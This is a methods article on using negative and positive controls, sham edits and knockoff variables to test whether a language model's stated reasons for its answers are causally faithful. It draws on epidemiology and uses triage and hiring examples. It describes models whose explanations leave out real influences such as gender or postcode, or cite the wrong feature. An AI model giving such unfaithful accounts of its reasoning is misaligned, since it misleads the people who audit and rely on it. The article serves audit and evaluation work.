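# Negative controls for testing whether a model's stated reasons are causal

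## What negative controls are, and what a model's stated reason claims

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect if a causal claim is true and the method of testing it is sound. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug kills bacteria treats one dish with the drug and another with the same liquid without the drug. If the bacteria in the second dish die too, something else in the procedure is killing them, and the first dish is only weak evidence that the drug works. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, adopted the idea because they must often infer causes from records of what people happened to do.

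Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a similar problem. They can give reasons for their answers, and each reason is a causal claim that certain parts of the input led to the answer and the rest did not matter much.

### What a stated reason claims

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort emergency patients by urgency. The model receives a short note about a 58-year-old woman with chest pain. It rates the case very urgent and gives as its reason that the pain spreads to her left arm and her blood pressure is low. This explanation is a stated reason, meaning a model's account of what drove its output. A stated reason may come before the answer, as written working called a chain of thought, or after it, as a post hoc explanation. The arm pain and low blood pressure are the cited features, the parts of the input that the stated reason identifies as influences on the output.

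Taken as a causal claim, the explanation has a testable implication: without the arm pain and the low blood pressure, the rating would have been different, or at least would probably have been. It also loosely implies that the factors it leaves out, such as the patient's sex, her first name and the wording of the note, did not affect the rating. This implication is only loose because nobody expects an explanation to list every influence. Still, if the model would have given a man with the same symptoms a lower rating, an explanation that mentions only symptoms is misleading.

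Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the output, regardless of how convincing it sounds. A doctor might find the model's explanation convincing because arm pain and low blood pressure are good grounds for urgency, but the model may have rated the note urgent because it contained the word "ambulance". Perhaps notes that mentioned an ambulance nearly always came from urgent cases in its training data. A model that wrote "I rated this urgent because the note mentions an ambulance" would sound like a poor clinician but might be faithful.

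*Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes this measurable by defining it as the alignment between the causal effects of concepts in the input and the rate at which the model's explanations mention them. The definition uses concepts, such as the patient's age, rather than individual words because explanations usually refer to concepts. It uses the effects in the particular question at hand because the model is explaining one answer, not its average behaviour. Alignment is poor if changing the patient's sex often changes the answer but the explanations hardly ever mention sex, or if they always mention blood pressure but changing it has no effect. Detecting either fault requires measuring the causal effects, because the explanations alone don't reveal them.

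### Causal effects and confounding

Statisticians define a causal effect as a difference between potential outcomes. For example, suppose A = 1 if a person receives a vaccine and A = 0 if she does not, and Y indicates whether she later goes to hospital. Y(1) is the outcome she would have with the vaccine, and Y(0) is the outcome she would have without it. The vaccine's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect in a population is the mean of that difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

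Nobody ever sees both potential outcomes for the same person. Researchers therefore compare people who took the vaccine with people who did not, and that comparison contains two things at once:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + ( E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] )

The first term on the right is the effect of the vaccine on those who took it. The bracket is the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had taken it. Epidemiologists call this difference confounding when it arises because a common cause influences both who takes the vaccine and who falls ill. A randomised trial makes the bracket zero on average because chance decides who gets the vaccine, but in observational records it can be nonzero even on average.

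The bias from confounding can be large. Suppose 1,000 fit pensioners each have a 2% chance of going to hospital this winter, and 1,000 frail ones each have a 10% chance. A vaccine that has no effect on this risk is taken by 800 of the fit pensioners and 400 of the frail ones. Among the 1,200 vaccinated people, 56 go to hospital, or 4.7%. Among the 800 unvaccinated people, 64 go, or 8%. The risk ratio, which is the risk in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the unvaccinated group, is 0.58. An analyst who ignored frailty would wrongly conclude that the vaccine cut the risk of going to hospital by 42%.

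If the records show who is frail, the analyst can compare people who are similarly frail. The analyst can't do this reliably when frailty is missing from the records or recorded badly.

### The influenza vaccine study

Observational studies had found that older people who had the influenza vaccine were at far lower risk of death and hospitalisation during the flu season than those who had not. Lisa Jackson and colleagues suspected that confounding explained part of the difference. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), they followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the risks of vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after the flu season. The vaccine has no influenza to protect people from before the season starts, so the risk ratio then should be close to 1.

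| Period | Risk ratio for death from any cause (95% interval) | Risk ratio for pneumonia hospitalisation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The flu vaccine seemed to cut pneumonia hospitalisation by 18% during flu season, but by 28% before the season, when there was almost no flu. The apparent protection against death was also greatest before the season. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that the bias visible before the season was large enough to account for the whole association during it. They also adjusted for the diagnoses in each person's medical records, which is the usual remedy, but this moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods.

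Later accounts of negative controls use another outcome, hospitalisation for injury, and report a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91). A flu vaccine does not prevent injuries, yet the apparent protection against injury is about as large as the apparent protection against pneumonia during the flu season. This is reason to doubt that the pneumonia figure reflects only the vaccine's effect.

Vaccinated people may have a lower risk of both pneumonia and injury for reasons other than the vaccine. The common explanation is health-seeking behaviour, meaning that people who turn up for a vaccine may also look after themselves in other ways that keep them out of hospital. Jackson's team put more weight on frailty. The University of Bristol's *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study* describes their companion study of 252 people who died during a flu season and 572 others of matching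 age. People who needed help with things like walking or bathing were more likely to die and less likely to have had the vaccine. A lower rate of injury among the vaccinated would show that the groups differ in some way that matters for health, but deciding between the two explanations would take further work.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes two objections to the pre-season comparison. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months on either side of the season, so the vaccine could have a real effect then. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that vaccination is common among frail patients, which does not fit well with the explanation that frail people go unvaccinated. But when Wong and colleagues reanalysed a cohort with an instrumental variable, a method that looks for something close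 to chance in who got the vaccine, the off-season effects disappeared, which supports reading them as bias. Injury admissions have the advantage of avoiding Hak's objection, because there is no reason to expect the vaccine to prevent broken hips even if some influenza is circulating in October.

A failed control is evidence that bias has contaminated an estimate, but there may well still be a real effect. Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, also found lower risk among vaccinated people before the flu season, but the association grew stronger once influenza arrived. They estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of hospitalisations for pneumonia and influenza in people aged 65 and over (3.3 to 13.5%), and they found no significant effect on admissions for trauma.

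### Negative control outcomes and negative control exposures

Injury admission is an example of a negative control outcome, a variable that the supposed cause should not affect. Epidemiologists call the supposed cause the exposure, which here is the vaccine. The reasoning can be drawn as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a possible direct effect. One arrow runs from general health to vaccination, because healthier people get the vaccine more often. Two more run from general health to influenza hospitalisation and to injury. The study is meant to measure the effect shown by a fourth arrow, from vaccination to influenza hospitalisation. No arrow connects vaccination and injury, so if the two are still associated in the data, the association must come from general health.

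In the equation above, let Z stand for injury. Since the vaccine has no effect on injury, Z(1) and Z(0) are the same for everybody and the causal term is zero, so any remaining difference between the groups is bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn against subtracting this difference from the influenza estimate as if the bias were the same in both, because general health may affect injury and influenza to different extents, or even in opposite directions.

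A negative control exposure reverses the arrangement by using a variable that should not affect the outcome of interest. The standard example concerns smoking in pregnancy. Babies of mothers who smoke weigh less at birth, but their families may also differ in other ways, such as income and diet. Fathers' smoking is associated with many of the same family circumstances but has almost no way of reaching the womb. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* reports that the mother's smoking is strongly related to birth weight while the father's is unrelated to it, which strengthens the case that smoking itself reduces birth weight. For obesity in the child, however, both parents' smoking shows a similar relation, which casts doubt on an effect in the womb.

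In the diagram, family circumstances have arrows to the mother's smoking, the father's smoking and birth weight. The father's smoking has no direct arrow to birth weight, but it may have one to the mother's smoking, since it is harder to quit when one's partner smokes. Penning de Vries and Groenwold allow for this in their definition, which says that a negative control exposure must not affect the outcome except possibly through the exposure of interest. Analysts therefore hold the mother's smoking constant when they look at the father's. *Do natural experiments have an important future* gives an example from ALSPAC, a British study of children from birth, with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as the outcome. The link with the father's smoking was as strong as the link with the mother's, even where the mother did not smoke, so something about the families is a more likely explanation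 than nicotine in the womb.

A positive control, the counterpart to both, is a variable known to have an effect. It checks whether a study could have found an effect at all. *Causal inference with observational data* describes both positive and negative controls, and gives an example of a negative one. Smoking is associated with suicide, and one can think of reasons why it might cause it. But smoking is equally strongly associated with homicide, where a causal explanation is implausible, and this casts doubt on the causal explanation for suicide too.

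### From laboratory practice to epidemiology

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning behind negative controls to specificity, one of the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for judging whether an association is causal. The idea is that a real cause tends to produce particular effects, so an exposure that seems to protect against everything from pneumonia to broken bones is probably a proxy for something else.

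Epidemiologists used negative controls well before the method had a settled name. *Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections* (2025) cites Broome and colleagues, who used the method in 1980 to remove confounding from an estimate of vaccine effectiveness, and a 1984 paper by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. The term "negative control" became popular in epidemiology through a 2010 article by Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen. They drew on the practice of experimenters, who routinely leave out or neutralise the key ingredient of a treatment, or measure something the treatment cannot affect, to see whether a result appears anyway.

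Lipsitch and his co-authors require a control to have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is paired with, and to be open to the same sources of bias as the comparison it checks. The second requirement is called comparability. Injury admissions are useful because general health affects them too. A flu vaccine also cannot change a person's birth month, but an analyst would learn nothing about frailty from a null result there.

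Researchers have often applied the definition loosely. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to address and only 4.3% gave a reason for assuming the control shared it. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues take a rival approach that does not consider shared bias when choosing controls. They collect many exposures that should have no effect, 37 and 67 in their two original case studies, and use the spread of the estimates for these exposures to judge how surprising the main result is.

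### What changes when the subject is a model

An auditor of a language model is in a much better position than Jackson's team was. Let A now be a feature of the input, such as the patient's sex in the note, and Y the model's urgency rating. The auditor can submit the note as written and again with the sex changed, to get both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same case. Health habits don't affect which version the model receives, so the kind of confounding that biased the vaccine estimates is gone. Negative controls might therefore seem unnecessary.

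Tests of a model's stated reasons need negative controls because other causes can also change its answer. One minor cause is that models can answer the same prompt differently. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage by language models, ran a random sample of 500 patient descriptions through Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice, with identical text and the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. Any change of answer between the two runs is noise, and only changes beyond that level can count as an effect of the patient's gender. The audit calls this a test-retest control. It also fits the epidemiological definition of a negative control, though applying that term here is an adaptation.

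Edits that change more than the auditor intended are a more serious threat. Changing a patient from a woman to a man means rewriting several words, and a model may respond to the rewording itself. *EQUITRIAGE* held the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies constant, and excluded 22 descriptions, such as those of pregnancy or prostate complaints, where the swap would have made no clinical sense. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured this problem on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. For each gender swap, it also had another model paraphrase a randomly chosen sentence of the question, changing about the same share of the text. In a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the gender swaps had no significantly greater effect than the paraphrases. In a 70-billion-parameter model they did (p = 0.016 on one of the two measures),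 but the difference was modest and much smaller than the raw effect of the swaps. Without the paraphrases, an auditor would have overestimated the influence of gender in both models.

Features that occur together in the data are another difficulty. Patients who arrive by ambulance are also more likely to have low blood pressure and to have received oxygen on the way. If a model relies on signs of an ambulance journey and the auditor deletes only the word "ambulance", the mention of oxygen may keep the answer the same, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the ambulance had no effect. First names cause a related problem, because a name can suggest both gender and race. *EQUITRIAGE* drew its replacement names from pools matched on both, so that changing the gender would not also change the race. Sometimes an auditor cannot edit the input and has to compare existing cases with and without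 a feature. Confounding can then bias the comparison, as it does in epidemiology, and negative controls can serve their original purpose there, including in methods that combine an exposure control with an outcome control to correct the bias.

The last threat, which has no close parallel in the vaccine study, is that measured faithfulness depends on how explanations are classified. Someone has to decide whether an explanation mentions a feature as a reason, and auditors usually leave that decision to software. *Lie to Me* (2026) slipped hints into test questions for 12 models and collected the 10,276 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. A language model acting as judge classified 69.7% of these responses as faithful. A pipeline that searched for keywords, and used a language model only when the result was ambiguous, classified 82.6% of the same responses as faithful. The choice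 of classifier can also change how models rank. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared the same two classifiers and found that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

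## Stating the claim and choosing variables that should have no effect

To test a stated reason, we must first turn it into predictions. Suppose a warehouse uses a language model to screen forklift driver applications, and the model rejects an applicant "for lacking the required licence". The missing licence is the cited feature. The application also gives the applicant's name, postcode, work history and hobbies, none of which appear in the explanation.

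### The claims inside a stated reason

Let f be 1 if the application lists the licence and 0 if it doesn't, and let g be the postcode. Y(f, g) is the decision the model would make with that licence status and that postcode if the rest of the application stayed the same, where 1 is an interview and 0 a rejection. The explanation then contains three claims:

- The licence had an effect: Y(1, g) differs from Y(0, g).
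- The effect had the stated direction: Y(1, g) is greater than Y(0, g), so having the licence would have helped.
- Uncited features such as the postcode had no effect: Y(f, g) = Y(f).

For one rejected applicant, the claims about effect and direction are either both true or both false, because a rejection can only change into an interview. Over many applications, the licence can affect decisions without helping applicants on average. Suppose an auditor adds the licence to 200 applications that lack it, and 30 decisions change. The flip rate, which is the share of cases in which an edit changes the answer in either direction, is 15%. If all 30 decisions changed from rejection to interview, the licence works as the explanation implies. If 15 changed each way, the flip rate is still 15%, but the total number of interviews stays the same.

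The postcode test carries the opposite risk. The claim is that changing the postcode never changes a decision, and an average can hide violations. If a new postcode gets ten applicants an interview and loses ten others theirs, its average effect is zero even though it changed twenty decisions. So the auditor should look at the direction of changes when she tests the licence, and count changes in both directions when she tests the postcode.

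Epidemiologists call a condition like Y(f, g) = Y(f) an exclusion restriction. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) uses one to define a negative control exposure: Y(a, z) = Y(a), where a is the exposure and z the control, so changing z does not change the outcome when a is fixed. The control must also be independent of the potential outcomes once the analyst has accounted for the confounders. An auditor who sets the postcode herself, without regard to the rest of the application, meets this second requirement.

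Using the equation for stated reasons is an adaptation of its use in epidemiology. Epidemiologists assume that the equation holds and use it to look for bias in a study, because they have good biological grounds to think, for example, that a father's smoking hardly reaches the womb. The auditor has no such grounds, since a language model can respond to anything in the application, so the equation is the claim she tests. If the postcode appears to have an effect, either the model uses postcodes or something is wrong with the test, and she needs further controls to find out which.

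### What the results support

The table below gives the possible results when the auditor changes the licence and the postcode separately. A "change" means a difference larger than she would see from running the same application twice.

| Adding the licence | Changing the postcode | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the applicant | No change | The licence was a reason. The postcode gives no ground for doubting the explanation, though another uncited feature might. |
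| Helps the applicant | Changes the result | The licence was a reason, but it was not the only influence. |
| No change | Changes the result | The postcode is an influence that the explanation leaves out. The test gives no support for the licence. |
| No change | No change | The test supports neither. The model may have relied on something else, the test may be too weak, or several defects may each have been enough for rejection. |
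| Lowers the applicant's score | Either | The licence matters, but in the wrong direction. |

If the postcode affects the decision, the claim that the model rejected the applicant only because of the licence is false, though the licence may also have mattered. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a bank that refuses a woman a loan and tells her she would have got it with an income of €100,000 instead of €50,000. This may be true even if a man with her income would have got the loan. They point out that the model's owner can then conceal the bias by choosing which true explanation to give. Testing only the cited feature would not reveal the bias, because raising her income does change the decision.

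A null result for the postcode doesn't show that the licence mattered, because a model that rejected every application would also pass the postcode test. The cited feature therefore needs its own test.

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) evaluates models that name the emotion in a face and explain the choice by facial muscle movements. The sensitivity arm tests changes that should alter the answer, and the invariance arm tests changes that should not. A verified causal graph determines which changes belong in each arm. Hiring models rarely come with such a graph, so the auditor has to sort the changes using the stated reason and the rules of the job.

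*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two sides in one definition. The researchers change the prompt and record whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the change. The explanation is faithful if both happen or neither does. In their example, a model judges that a colleague who stayed late was being generous. When they add the word "secretly", the model decides he was trying to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy rather than still talk about generosity.

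When neither edit changes anything, the auditor needs a positive control. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, call this a non-null control and give the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective layer called a biofilm. Some wells contain no compound, so biofilm should grow freely there. Others contain an antibiotic known to stop its growth completely. If either kind of well gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

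For the rejected applicant, a suitable positive control is a version of the application that meets every requirement in the job advertisement. If the model rejects that version too, adding the licence could never have changed the decision, so the null result for the licence is little evidence about the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies similar caution to tests of models' internal workings. It treats a claim that fails its control as only "not established", and a claim that passes as still needing further support.

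### When two defects are each enough

Suppose the job requires both a licence and two years' experience, and the applicant has neither. Let h be 1 if she has the experience. A model that applies the rules correctly gives these decisions:

| | No experience (h = 0) | Experience (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No licence (f = 0) | Reject | Reject |
| Licence (f = 1) | Reject | Interview |

The applicant is in the top left cell. Adding only the licence moves her down one row, and adding only the experience moves her across, but the model still rejects her in both cases. According to the table of results above, neither defect is supported as a reason, although most people would say that both were reasons.

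Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a problem for the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the common definition, in which two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome, and notes that no member of such a set is then a but-for cause. Like many theories of causation, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) still treats the overdetermining events as actual causes. Asher and colleagues use "overdetermination" differently. In their loan example, a higher income or a different sex would each have changed the decision by itself, so the but-for test counts both as causes.

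If auditors use the same test as in the experiment with the word "secretly", they will call an explanation faithful only when it mentions a factor that changes the model's output or omits one that doesn't. They will therefore mark "for lacking the required licence" as unfaithful here, because it mentions the licence, but adding the licence doesn't change the output.

One remedy is to test sufficiency separately. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) explains that the but-for test captures whether a feature was necessary for the output, while a sufficient feature would lead to that output whatever values the other features had. No feature meets this standard even in the paper's simple linear example. The auditor can check a weaker version by deleting the licence from applications that the model accepts. If the model then rejects them, a missing licence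 can be enough for rejection in an otherwise acceptable application.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends much the same for research on the internal components of neural networks. He uses the philosopher Ned Hall's example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time misses both causes. Mueller advises researchers to switch components on as well as off, and to intervene on combinations of them. Applying this advice to parts of an application is an adaptation, but the logic is the same.

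The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten possible defects give 45 pairs to repair and 1,023 combinations in all. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which here would mean making the single repair that helps most, keeping it, and looking for the next. Starting from a fully qualified application and introducing one defect at a time takes even fewer tests, only ten for ten defects.

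A graded output also helps, because it can show an effect that leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a model's score starts at 2 and drops by 3 for a missing licence and by 3 for missing experience, and the model offers an interview when the score is above zero. An applicant who lacks both scores −4. Adding the licence raises the score to −1, which is still a rejection, but the auditor can see the change. Mueller expects most causes in neural networks to add up like this, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The method fails if the score has a floor, since the score may already be so low that repairing one defect makes no visible difference.

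No edit to the application can distinguish this case from a related one called preemption. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have, most philosophers would say that only Suzy's rock was a cause. Similarly, a hiring model might reject the applicant for insufficient experience and consider the licence only when the experience is sufficient. Its decisions would match the table above, but "for lacking the required licence" would be the wrong explanation. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking inside the model, where researchers have already found preemption. Mueller cites components that take over a task when another component is disabled.

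Overdetermination can also hide the influence of an uncited feature. If postcode replaces experience in the table, the model interviews only licensed applicants from the south of the city. An auditor who takes an unlicensed applicant from the north and changes only her postcode will see another rejection and conclude that postcode doesn't matter. But Y(f, g) = Y(f) has to hold for licensed applicants (f = 1) as well as unlicensed ones (f = 0). The auditor should therefore test all four combinations of licence and postcode, which will show that licensed applicants get an interview only if they have a southern postcode.

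Some explanation methods report overdetermination directly. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) presents one for image classifiers. The method divides an image into segments, replaces segments with the matching ones from a contrasting image, and lists the overdetermining causes separately in its explanation.

### Three requirements for a control

Once the auditor has decided that a feature should have no effect, they still have to check that it would be an informative control. Shi and colleagues give three criteria for this in epidemiology, and each has a counterpart for models.

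**Irrelevance.** The rules of the task and the stated reason should together imply that the feature makes no difference. In hiring, postcode fails this requirement if the job involves being on call and the employer wants people who live within half an hour of the warehouse. Sex fails it in some diagnoses, because a doctor would rightly consider different causes of lower abdominal pain in men and women. If such a feature affects the model's output, the explanation still left something out, but the omission is much less damning than it would be for a feature that nobody could defend using.

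Shi and colleagues stress that data alone cannot establish that a variable is irrelevant, so researchers must rely on knowledge of the subject. Bots and colleagues describe how drug safety researchers check product labels, textbooks, trials, case reports and animal studies for evidence of a link before they accept that a medicine doesn't cause an illness. For an auditor, the equivalent sources would be the job advertisement, the employer's hiring policy and the instructions in the model's prompt.

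*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* uses causal diagrams to express the requirement of shared bias. A negative control outcome should have the same arrows in and out as the real outcome, except the arrow from the exposure, and the timing should also be similar. For example, in a study of acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination, fractures can reveal bias from changes in hospital capacity. Both conditions have severe symptoms, so a crowded hospital is likely to affect how both are recorded.

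When the auditor edits the input, the main source of bias is the editing itself. Adding a licence adds a line to the application, while changing a postcode replaces a few characters. If the model tends to favour longer applications, the licence will seem to have an effect, and changing the postcode will not reveal this bias. A comparable control would add a line of similar length in the same place, as sham edits do.

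A control can also fail because it is correlated with the cited feature. Suppose 80 of 100 rural applicants hold the licence and 40 of 100 urban ones do, and the model interviews everyone with a licence and nobody else. The interview rate is 80% for rural postcodes and 40% for urban ones, even though the model ignores postcodes. Analysts can avoid this by holding the licence fixed, as they do with the mother's smoking when they study the father's. Among licensed applicants, the interview rate is 100% for both kinds of postcode, so the false effect disappears.

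Editing the postcode directly would remove this problem, but direct editing doesn't help if the control is itself evidence about the licence. If the auditor changes "six years as a forklift driver" to "six years as a shop assistant", the model may reasonably become less confident that the applicant is licensed, so an effect of that edit would not refute an explanation that cites the licence.

A negative control needs adequate statistical power. One that would show no effect even if something were wrong gives false reassurance. Shi and colleagues warn against controls that are very rare or only weakly related to the confounder. A model audit has similar faults if it tests too few applications or makes edits that are too slight. If changing the postcode alters 2% of decisions, an auditor who tests 50 applications has a 36% chance of seeing no change (0.98 to the power of 50). With 200 applications,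 the chance falls to about 2%. The test is weak however many applications she uses if she only swaps a postcode for that of a similar neighbouring district, or only tests applicants whom the model would reject anyway.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that power to detect an effect on the control differs from power to detect bias in the main result, because the bias may be small in one and large in the other. They also note that opposite biases can cancel out, and that a finite sample can never prove that an association is exactly zero. An auditor can reduce the risk of cancellation by counting individual flips, which epidemiologists can't do because they see only one outcome for each person.

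### Where to find controls

Shi and colleagues group published negative controls by the strategy researchers used to find them. One strategy relies on timing. The future can't cause the past, so studies of air pollution and health have used later pollution levels as a negative control exposure. Other studies rely on distance. One asthma study used pollution in a faraway city, and studies of sigmoidoscopy, a camera examination of only the lower part of the colon, used deaths from tumours higher in the colon. Researchers also choose outcomes that resemble the one being studied but arise through a different mechanism, such as appendicitis admissions in a study of air pollution and asthma.

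All of these strategies can be adapted to the hiring model. A reference letter that arrives after the model's decision cannot have influenced it. If the company's records still show that interviewed applicants have better letters, those applicants probably differ from the others in ways that would bias a simple comparison of licensed and unlicensed applicants. For controls based on timing, Shi and colleagues require that the outcome not influence the later exposure. The reference letters would violate this condition if referees wrote more warmly after hearing about an interview.

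For distance, the auditor can use another person's application. If the model receives several applications in one prompt and judges each against a fixed standard, adding a licence to one shouldn't change the decision on another. But it may properly do so if the applicants are competing for a single vacancy.

An analogous feature is probably the most useful of the three for testing this explanation. The auditor can add a motorcycle licence instead of the forklift licence. The edit is nearly the same length, goes in the same place and contains the word "licence", but a motorcycle licence doesn't qualify anyone to drive a forklift. If it helps applicants as much as the forklift licence does, the model seems to be responding to licences in general, and "the required licence" is the wrong description of what the applicants lacked.

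She can also look for negative control outcomes, which are other outputs that the licence shouldn't affect. For example, she could ask the model to rate the spelling in each application. If adding a correctly spelled licence raises the spelling rating, the edit has improved the model's general impression of the applicant. The rating has to come from a separate request, because Shi and colleagues rule out a control outcome that the real outcome can influence, and a rejection already in the model's context may make it rate the spelling more harshly.

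### Knockoff variables

Researchers can also create negative controls. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that gives every feature in a dataset an artificial copy called a knockoff. The goal was to find which of many features an outcome depends on, because testing correlated features one at a time makes irrelevant ones look important.

A knockoff must meet two conditions. First, it must carry no further information about the outcome once the real features are known, which is guaranteed if the analyst creates it without looking at the outcome. Second, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Shuffling the postcodes among the applicants would fail the second condition, because the shuffled postcodes would lose their relationship to the licences. A proper knockoff of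 the postcode is related to the licence, the work history and every other feature in the same way as the real postcode is. The first condition corresponds to irrelevance and the second to comparability.

The analyst then fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the real features and the knockoffs together. She computes the importance of each feature, Z, and of its knockoff, Z̃, and takes the difference:

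W = Z − Z̃

A large positive W is evidence that the feature matters. If the feature doesn't matter, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst can use this symmetry to estimate how many of her findings are false. Suppose 20 features have W of at least some threshold t, and 2 have W of −t or less. Then about 2 of the 20 probably don't matter either, which is a false discovery rate of about 10%. When Candès and colleagues applied the method to genetic data on Crohn's disease from the United Kingdom, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

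They also propose a simpler test for a single feature, the conditional randomisation test. An auditor would repeatedly replace the postcodes in her dataset with new ones drawn from the distribution of postcodes among applicants who are otherwise alike. Each time, she would recompute how important postcode appears to be. If the real postcodes look no more important than the substitutes, she has no evidence that the decisions depend on postcode.

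To audit the hiring model with knockoffs, she would take its past decisions as the outcome and the recorded features of each application as the inputs. The model never saw the knockoffs, so they can't have influenced it. But she must know the joint distribution of the features, at least approximately, which is feasible for forms with fixed fields and much harder for free text. It is easiest if she generates the applications herself. Candès and colleagues consider a similar case favourable, in which researchers vary the inputs of a climate model according to a distribution they have chosen. Knockoffs also account only for features in the dataset. If the model responds to writing style, which nobody recorded, and style varies by postcode, the postcode can still look important.

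### Why use several controls

A failed control rarely identifies its own cause. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* makes this point about medical studies, where an association with a negative control outcome may come from confounding or from differences in how carefully doctors look for illness in the two groups. Several controls that differ in known ways can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the auditor of the hiring model gets these results:

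| Change to the application | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Forklift licence added | 15% |
| Motorcycle licence added | 9% |
| Hobby added | 3% |
| Postcode changed | 2% |
| No change, model run again | 2% |

With only the postcode as a control, she would have concluded that the forklift licence has an effect well above the noise and that the model's explanation is sound. The motorcycle licence result casts doubt on this, because a licence unrelated to the job produces more than half of the apparent effect. The hobby result rules out the simplest alternative, that the model favours applications with an extra line. Most plausibly, the model gives some credit for any licence and more for the relevant one, so its explanation is partly correct.

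More controls also raise the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor uses 20 independent controls and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails by luck is 64%. Bots and colleagues think it is unclear how much additional controls help detect bias, because controls that disagree are hard to interpret and averaging them can hide bias that the individual results show. They report a suggestion to rank the controls beforehand by how likely each is to meet its assumptions. For the forklift licence, the motorcycle licence would rank above the postcode because it is more comparable. Schuemie's approach, which calibrates the main result against many controls, depends less on any single one.

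Bots and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. In the example, the auditor might decide that a control passes if its flip rate is within two percentage points of the rate for unchanged applications. The hobby and the postcode would then pass, and the motorcycle licence would fail. If she chose the limit after seeing the results, she could set it at eight points and pass all three.

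## Editing the input to test a cited feature

The usual way to test a cited feature is counterfactual input editing, in which the auditor changes the feature and checks whether the answer changes too. For the rejected forklift driver, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the features of the application, including those that the explanation leaves out.
2. Change one of them, for example by adding a forklift licence, and keep everything else the same.
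3. Run the model on both versions, several times each if its answers vary.
4. Measure how far the answer moved.
5. Compare this effect with what the explanation says about the feature.

A target edit is an edit meant to change only one chosen feature. Published tests differ mostly in what they change and in how they compare the edit's effect with the model's explanation.

### Inserting words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into the input and looked for cases where an insertion changed the answer but the new explanation didn't mention it. In one example, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not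 all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention colour.

The models were versions of T5, which is tiny by current standards, trained on human-written explanations. For each question, the researchers tried inserting 16 random adjectives or adverbs, then tried 16 insertions from another model trained to produce ones that change the answer. They found at least one unfaithful explanation for up to 37% of the questions in the sentence-pair dataset and up to 59% in a common-sense dataset. More attempts would probably have found more failures, so these figures don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful.

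The test also has a loophole. An explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word, so it passes every time. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore asked whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that make little difference. They also measured influence by degree. The insertion test counts a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as an effect, because the preferred answer changes, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues used the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before the insertion (P) and after it (Q):

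TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

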